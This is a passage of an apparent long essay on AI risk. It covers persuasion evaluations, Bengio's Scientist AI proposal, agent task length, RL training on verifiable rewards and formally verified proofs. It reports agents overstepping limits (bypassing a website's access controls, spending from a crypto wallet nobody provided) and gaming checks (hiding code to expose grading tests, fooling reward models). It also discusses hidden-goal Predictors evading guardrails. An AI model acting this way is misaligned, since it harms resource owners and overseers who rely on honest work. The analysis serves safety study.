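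It is also unclear whether a flood of facts persuades people by engaging their reasoning or by bypassing it. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes look like rational persuasion, since each is a reason that the listener could in principle check, but nobody can check them that fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, much of the effect bypasses reasoning, and a detector that looks for guilt and false urgency would miss it.

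*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way around the problem by judging a model on the direction in which it changes people's opinions, not on how it persuades them. In a deliberative poll, a group of citizens discusses an issue in depth, and organisers record how their opinions change. The benchmark tests whether talking with a model changes people's opinions in the same direction as the citizens' discussion did. A model would not count as harmful merely for being influential. But the method works only for questions that such a poll has already covered, and it assumes that the discussion led the citizens to better views.

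### What developers do about persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, introduced in late 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of potentially severe risk to track, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

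The new framework covers only risks whose harms are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion is clearly measurable, but it probably failed the last criterion because its harms tend to build up over many conversations and individual effects fade. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to its removal. A slow harm can still be serious, since an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

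Five months later, Google moved in the opposite direction by adding a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably lead to severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends protecting the weights of such a model against theft, but not with the most burdensome measures, because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself. Google and OpenAI both seem to consider persuasion a slow risk, but only Google concluded that it should keep testing for persuasion under its main safety framework.

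Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. In a study with 610 people, the model was more persuasive than one-sided cards on most measures, but not significantly more so than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even without instructions to persuade anyone. This increase doesn't count toward the threshold, which is defined only by the effect on people, but it makes Gemini 3 Pro worse than the older model by Akbulut and colleagues' account of process harm.

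Anthropic found in measurements published in 2024 that each generation of its models wrote more persuasive arguments than the last, and that Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those written by people. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistently persuasive model in the later experiments with debaters and canvassers.

Few developers, if any, say they have trained a model to be less persuasive, though Anthropic and Moonshot say they limited their models' hacking skills. Companies instead restrict certain uses, and some now train models to refuse the worst requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tests whether models will try to talk people into things such as committing a crime. In earlier tests, many models readily complied. Newer GPT and Claude models did so less often, while Gemini got worse. Such refusals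 can stop a terrorist recruiter from using a hosted chatbot, but they do little about the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which anyone can run on a laptop and which needed only a reward model to match the GPT-4o of 2024.

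## Scientific skill without autonomous action: the Scientist AI proposal

Unlike a chatbot, which does nothing until somebody talks to it, an AI agent works toward a goal over many steps, using software tools and choosing its own next move. This autonomy makes agents useful, but it also lets them do harm that nobody asked for. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has proposed building Scientist AI, which would be excellent at science but take no actions of its own. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

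### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set up a public page of cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one case, after a government website refused a model's request for data, the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another AI model grading the work marked some of the responses correct.

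In another case, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and paid from it to finish its task. Its reasoning included the question of permission but ended with the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Leaving hacking out of training might have prevented the download but probably not the payment, because spending from an exposed wallet takes little skill.

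OpenAI didn't discover three of the four cases it published in October until months after they happened, so there may well be more. But the company hasn't said how many runs went well, so the cases don't show how common this behaviour is.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes these behaviours to the way companies train agents. Reinforcement learning rewards any cheating that the grader misses. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to expose the tests that would decide its grade. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. Bengio warns that the behaviour could still become more severe as models improve,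 unless companies change how they train.

### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the original design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a wide range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes in the world to others. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

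The system combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and the local council asks whether the fish would recover if a factory upstream closed. The world model might propose the factory's waste, a parasite and unusually warm water as possible causes. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and can be stated briefly. If two theories fit equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

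Suppose the weights come out at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chances of recovery under the three theories are 90, 10 and 20 percent. The inference machine averages them:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.59

An ordinary neural network might settle on the waste theory and answer 90 percent. Averaging over theories should prevent that overconfidence. Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

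Bengio and colleagues also remove persistence. An agent needs a lasting record of its goal and situation, but a Scientist AI would remember nothing from earlier questions. The data and the weighting rule also fix a single correct probability for each question, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. Self-fulfilling predictions are an exception. Predicting that a bank will fail can start the panic that ruins it, while predicting that it will survive can keep depositors calm, so either answer could prove correct. One proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

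### Training on claims and facts

Most text was written by people who may have been mistaken, dishonest or trying to get something. A language model trained to continue such text learns to imitate them, including their goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer version of the design that addresses this by rewriting the training data to separate claims from facts. A press release about a drug would become "the company wrote, on this date, that the drug works". "The drug works" would be a separate statement, and the model would have to estimate its probability as one possible explanation for what the company wrote. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts from the start. The paper specifies what this rewriting must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method.

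The other main requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on what happens after people use the model's predictions. The model learns only from a fixed set of data, so it may not be rewarded for pleasing users or completing tasks in the world. Developers also may not choose between versions of the model based on how each version's predictions turned out after release. Commercial developers would find that hard to accept, since they would normally want to keep the version their customers liked best.

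The 2026 design also renames and rearranges the components. A Predictor estimates probabilities, and an Explainer suggests intermediate statements that might help, much as a chain of reasoning does. The Predictor's estimates have to be consistent with one another. If it gives a flood a probability of 0.2, and gives a bridge closing tomorrow a probability of 0.9 with a flood and 0.05 without one, then the overall probability of closure must be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Training would penalise the Predictor for answering 0.4 when asked directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a model that breaks this rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the question. Ordinary language models have failed simpler consistency tests than this.

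In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune existing language models to estimate risks. In the long term, they want to train new models from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up human goals. The world model could generate much of the training data. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman at Go by practising on games generated from rules that fit on a page of code. Nobody has yet tried the proposal's preferred statistical methods at the scale of frontier models.

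### Choosing experiments and judging agents

In research, the system would suggest the experiment that it expects to reduce uncertainty the most. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes". It is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment would come out positive 90 percent of the time under one theory and 10 percent under the other. On average it provides 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits. An experiment with chances of 60 and 40 percent provides only 0.03 bits, so the first is about 18 times as informative. Humans would run the chosen experiment and add the result to the data.

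A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent made a payment, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the payment would cause harm or break a rule, considering every plausible reading of the rule. If the probability exceeded a set threshold, the system would block the payment. This seems well suited to the cryptocurrency wallet case, where the rule was ambiguous and the model acted on the reading that let it finish the task. But Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so guarding a frontier agent would require a frontier Scientist AI.

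LawZero is a long way from that. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropists. That is very little for training a frontier model. By late 2026 it had published the formal safety argument, a non-technical overview and some experiments on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. In one experiment listed among LawZero's research, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activity. One of the disturbances resembled a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

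### Drexler's services and Aguirre's three properties

The engineer Eric Drexler had earlier argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, within a set time and budget. Together they could do whatever a general superintelligence could, including developing new services, but none of them would need long-term goals of its own.

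Drexler relies on narrow tasks for safety, whereas a Scientist AI would have broad knowledge. His account partly fits current products, which usually work on one request at a time. But companies have mostly built general models and adapted them to many tasks, so the separation between services often exists only in the software around the model.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He would permit systems with one or two of these properties and use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to prevent the combination of all three. A self-driving car would be allowed because it is autonomous but narrow, and a Scientist AI because it would be general and intelligent but not autonomous.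 Today's leading agents already have a good deal of all three properties, so companies would have to reduce at least one of them to comply.

### Can a tool keep up with an agent?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only inform people will lose out to systems that act. Agents don't have to wait for a human to carry out their advice. They should also become more intelligent, because they can learn to choose what to compute next, which data to learn from and what to observe, rather than waste effort on calculations and data that teach them little.

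Later progress supports him. Reinforcement learning trained o3 to work through problems in many steps, which made it far more capable than GPT-4o even though the two models had nearly equal pretraining losses.

The Scientist AI design can gain some of the same advantages. The Explainer chooses what to compute and another component proposes experiments, so Bengio and colleagues effectively accept that such choices matter. They want the choices to reduce uncertainty, not to bring about a preferred state of the world. That distinction is clear for calculations but less clear for experiments, because a system selected for informative results might favour tampering with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk in the 2025 paper and would exclude tampering from the experiments the system may consider, but someone would have to anticipate the forms it could take.

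Good science also involves long projects. A telescope takes years to build before it yields any data, so a method that ranks single experiments by what they will reveal might never suggest building one. The system could rank sequences of experiments instead, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking it for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. People could make the long-term plans themselves and consult the system at each step.

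Requiring human approval slows research more in some fields than in others. Approving the next stage of a two-year drug trial adds little delay. If a computer experiment takes ten minutes and a person needs an hour to approve it, the work takes seven times as long. Much AI research consists of computer experiments, so this requirement would slow the automated AI research that MacAskill most wants to restrict.

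A Scientist AI would have to compete with systems that need no approval. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper on its own. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes similar systems connected to automated laboratories, where each result informs the next experiment.

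### Putting the answers in a loop

A short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent. The program asks the system what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The goal and the memory that the designers kept out of the model are now in the program. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility and propose to deal with it through guardrails, security and law.

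*AI Safety* (2026) explains that the newer design deliberately uses external software to receive the goal, make a plan and propose actions, while the Predictor estimates the harm each action might do. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the system to agents as a direction of LawZero's current research. The proposal has therefore moved some way from avoiding agents toward building agents whose goals people can read in the code. Such agents would still be an improvement on those that pick up unintended goals in training.

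The design does much less against deliberate misuse, because anyone with the model's weights could write the loop and leave out the guardrail.

### Predicting agents without becoming one

An accurate model of the world has to predict people, companies and other AI systems, all of which pursue goals. To predict a swindler's next move, a neural network needs much of the reasoning the swindler uses. Critics worry that training might therefore produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which could understate the danger of some actions to get them past the guardrail.

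Bengio and colleagues first answered that a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to state and uses up computation that could have improved its predictions. In 2026 they offered a mathematical bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, counted as if someone had picked the Predictors at random before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

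They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. C should also be small, because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Neither number has been measured yet, and the argument about C is weaker. Training routinely finds networks that random choice would almost never produce. If the easiest way to predict schemers accurately also makes a network more likely to scheme, training could favour dangerous Predictors even though nothing rewards the danger. The paper counts such accidental links as part of C but can't rule out that they are strong.

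The bound also does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper concedes that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in the statements it produces. Its argument is more specific than a general hope that a system without goals will be harmless. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions.

### Reasoning scores and task length

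If autonomy always rose with reasoning ability, developers would find it much harder to build a model that excels at science but can't run a project alone. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. It is the estimated time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

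The time horizon is an indirect measure of endurance because longer tasks are often harder in other ways too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's estimate from May 2026 that the best public models succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks, but reached 80 percent only on tasks of about an hour and a half. If the models were equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of human work, they would have succeeded 92 percent of the time on those shorter tasks. This suggests that models often fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing a key idea. Better reasoning would therefore lengthen the time horizon even if a model became no better at working alone.

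Cheating inflates the figures as well. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering have moved apart slightly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Software engineering depends more on long work with tools, so a model can apparently lead in reasoning without leading in that kind of work. But the six-point gap between Astra's scores is small, equal to about five months of progress at the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov measured for the best open-weight models.

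The gap is clearer between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

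Other evaluations found similar limits. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Bengio wants scientific skill without autonomous action, but current models have developed in nearly the opposite way. They can complete long projects with little supervision when a program can check the result, but are weaker at judging which questions are worth asking or whether an argument is sound. A Scientist AI would need that judgement more than the ability to work alone.

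### The training that develops autonomy

Bengio distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning used to train current models. Reasoning training teaches a model to think before answering problems whose answers can be checked. Agentic training teaches it to complete tasks by using software and interacting with people. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of.

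Agentic training is the most direct source of long-horizon autonomy, so a developer could try leaving it out while keeping the reasoning training, much as Anthropic left out cyber tasks. Some autonomy would probably develop anyway, because training on long mathematical problems also rewards a model for following a plan and recovering from dead ends. Skills can improve without targeted practice, as hacking did in the Opus models.

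A developer could measure the effect of agentic training by giving two copies of a pretrained model the same reasoning training, then training only one as an agent. If the non-agentic copy had a much shorter time horizon but equally good scientific judgement, leaving out agentic training would be a practical way to limit autonomy. If the two had similar horizons, the developer would have to rely on restricting what the model can do. A Scientist AI would need further changes in either case, because even the less autonomous copy would have learned from human text in the ordinary way. Customers pay for agents, so a company that ran the experiment would have a strong commercial reason to sell the agentic copy.

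## Why mathematics came early: training on answers a program can check

Models became good at mathematics early because it suits reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This training needs many tasks and a program that marks each answer right or wrong, and mathematics problems with known answers make both easy to supply. Developers chose mathematics because the training worked, not to make AI safer. The choice may still have been lucky for safety, since the skill of writing proofs can also be used to prove that software behaves as intended.

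### How the training works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a widely used version of the algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
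3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The result of the comparison is called the advantage:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model toward each correct answer more strongly than it pushes it away from each wrong one. If six of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, so the push away from each mistake would be stronger.

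The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers set a small minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.

A model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it generates a group of 16 answers per problem and each answer has a 1 percent chance of being correct, about 15 percent of groups contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is one in 10,000, only about one group in 600 does, and the developer pays to generate the others even though the model learns nothing from them.

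Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when a faulty step leads to a correct answer, training reinforces that step too. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and it penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, drew wide attention to this kind of training. The company reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and that o1 solved 74 percent with one try per problem. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, but gave few details.

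DeepSeek published a detailed recipe four months later. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. They rewarded only correct final answers and a required format, and placed no conditions on the reasoning. During training, the model, named R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this stage of training included no examples of either.

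Automatic grading matters because the model produces so many answers during practice. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. At five minutes per answer, a person grading them full-time would need more than 200 years.

### Why judgement is harder to train

Ethical advice has no answer key, and the outcomes of long-range strategy arrive too late. If a model recommends a flood policy for a city, the city may need 20 years to find out whether the advice was right, and nobody can rerun those years with a different policy. Forecasting is easier to grade, although the developer has to wait for the event or use questions about the past. Hacking is unfortunately easy to grade, since an exploit either works or fails.

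Where no program can check an answer, developers can score it with a reward model or another language model. DeepSeek used a reward model for writing and general questions in the full version of R1. Guo and colleagues trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more of these steps, the model tended to learn how to get high scores from the reward model instead of how to write better answers.

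That final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. A language model also scores AlpacaEval, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from writing in a style that such models score highly.

Rubrics are a more careful way to use a judge. The developer lists what a good answer should contain, and the judge marks each item separately instead of giving one overall score. For the patient who wants to stop her antibiotics, an answer might earn points for explaining the risk of stopping, saying how strong the evidence is, and suggesting that she ask her doctor about side effects. This probably works well when experts agree on the list. It is less helpful for a strategic plan whose main merit is an idea nobody thought to list.

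The advantage formula makes a judge's mistakes especially harmful on hard questions. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are bad, but one fools the judge. Its advantage is √15, or +3.87, more than twice what a correct answer got in the earlier example. The rarer good answers are, the more strongly training rewards a bad one that fools the judge.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, similarly concludes that the less independent the reward is of the model being trained, the more the measured gains depend on patterns in the evaluator that the model can exploit. A company that uses one of its own models to grade another should therefore be especially suspicious of good results. At OpenAI, a grader has already marked answers correct that the model produced by getting around a government website's access controls.

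### Does mathematical training help elsewhere?

Gains in mathematics often don't spread to other skills, so developers need a separate way to grade judgement. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics without improving much elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally carried over more of their gains to other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

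Those models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the reward. Another learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including the reasoning. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

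| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical exams. "Other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0.

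Imitation did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but badly damaged the model's ordinary skills. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly changed how the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

The transfer from reinforcement learning is less impressive than it first appears, because about two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Pretrained models often give badly formatted answers, so part of that rise may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The medical score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2, and the score for following instructions from 69.2 to 70.0. None of the tests measured ethical judgement or strategy.

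The model's programming score improved more, from 29.7 to 40.6, although the model had trained only on mathematics. This is worrying for a developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics but not at hacking, because much of hacking is ordinary programming.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields, but needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, where the first three fields are common and the other three are rare.

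This suggests that transfer depends on what the model already knows, which would help anyone trying to hold back a skill that is rare in pretraining data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that reasoning learned from checkable problems helps much less with general question answering than with other checkable problems.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or, as Rathi and Radford argue, only draws out abilities it gained in pretraining. The answer affects how much a developer can limit a model's abilities by leaving out practice on particular skills.

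Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A on 10 percent of tries and problem B on 2 percent, and reinforcement learning raises A to 80 percent but lowers B to 0. The average success rate on a single try rises from 6 to 40 percent. With 128 tries, however, the pretrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the model trained with reinforcement learning can solve only A.

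Real models behaved somewhat like this. The trained versions did better when each model had one try, but the pretrained versions overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's successful answers to 25 of the hardest solvable questions on another test and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the questions.

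*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the same view. Training changed which answers the models gave, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. The test was narrow, and the result may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides opposing evidence. It selected problems that a model had not solved at the start and retested the model on them at intervals during training, with 256 tries. The model became able to solve some of them, including some from a test it had not trained on. The paper argues that overtraining reduces the total number of problems a model can solve, even as it learns to solve new ones, so the drop that Yue and colleagues observed doesn't rule out real learning.

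Still, failing 256 times does not prove that a model has no chance. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that an algorithm that learns from its own successes needs at least one to start.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at simple steps, which it then combines into solutions it could not produce before. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right 60 percent of the time, it completes the whole proof on 0.6 percent of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it completes the proof on 60 percent of attempts. For a user who needs the proof, this amounts to a new skill, even though the model could already do every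 step.

When developers withhold a dangerous skill from a model, its success over many tries may matter more than its success on the first. An attacker who can test exploits automatically can run a model that has had little practice writing them a hundred times and keep the one that works. Leaving out practice gives better protection on tasks where failed attempts are expensive or easy to notice.

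### What models proved in 2026

By 2026 this kind of training had helped produce models that could do research mathematics. Much of their work comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Lean is also a good grader for training because it checks the whole argument, not just the final answer.

In September, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. It proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to Willison's post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and its model GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in another 17.

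A month later, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems out of about 4,000 attempted. Of the 372, 63 percent were fully solved, and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired 14 others.

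The collection included a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. OpenAI's October method reduced it to 2.25, so doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November the company released a 111-page proof that no method can do better and said it had formalised the result in Lean. Several mathematicians have re-proved the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

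On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an article by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts the months of expert guidance behind the proof with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge said that he had pointed out the direction and Claude had proposed the key chain of argument, according to the Chinese news report *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (Huxiu, 2026).

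Written out in ordinary language, the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, so nobody has read it. Mathematicians accepted it within a day anyway. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library describe four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code successfully.
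- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The communities ran the last check on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic. This is a promising way to use work from an AI system that might cheat, provided a computer can check the work.

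### From proofs to verified programs

Formal verification applies the same method to software. A programmer writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and then produces a proof that the program always does it. A computer checks the proof. Unlike testing, which tries a limited number of inputs, a proof covers every possible input.

This could prevent flaws like the one Claude found in the image library CGIF. Anyone trying to prove that the library always stays within its reserved memory would have had to justify the assumption that compression never enlarges an image, and would have discovered that it was false. But a proof of this kind would not have stopped the attackers of autumn 2026 from using forgotten passwords.

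Verification has stayed rare because it is expensive. In 2009, Klein and colleagues finished verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 20 person-years. Few companies would pay for such a proof of a web browser, which has millions of lines and changes every few weeks.

AI could change this quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a verified form of Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Most of the programs were small and self-contained, and the models are now more than a year old. A system that can write 17 million lines of valid Lean should do much better.

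In a more recent example, two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. People used con-leche within a day of the Riemann proof's release, and Huxiu reports that Claude wrote it. However, a proof checker is unusually easy to specify, because logicians have spent more than a century defining what a valid proof is.

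Verified software would help defenders in a more lasting way than finding flaws one at a time, because a correct proof rules out a whole class of flaws. It could also strengthen the sandboxes that hold AI models during testing. Attackers would gain little from proving their own software correct. But they would benefit from the better programming that seems to come with mathematical training, without waiting for anyone to rewrite old systems.

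### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of specifying goals

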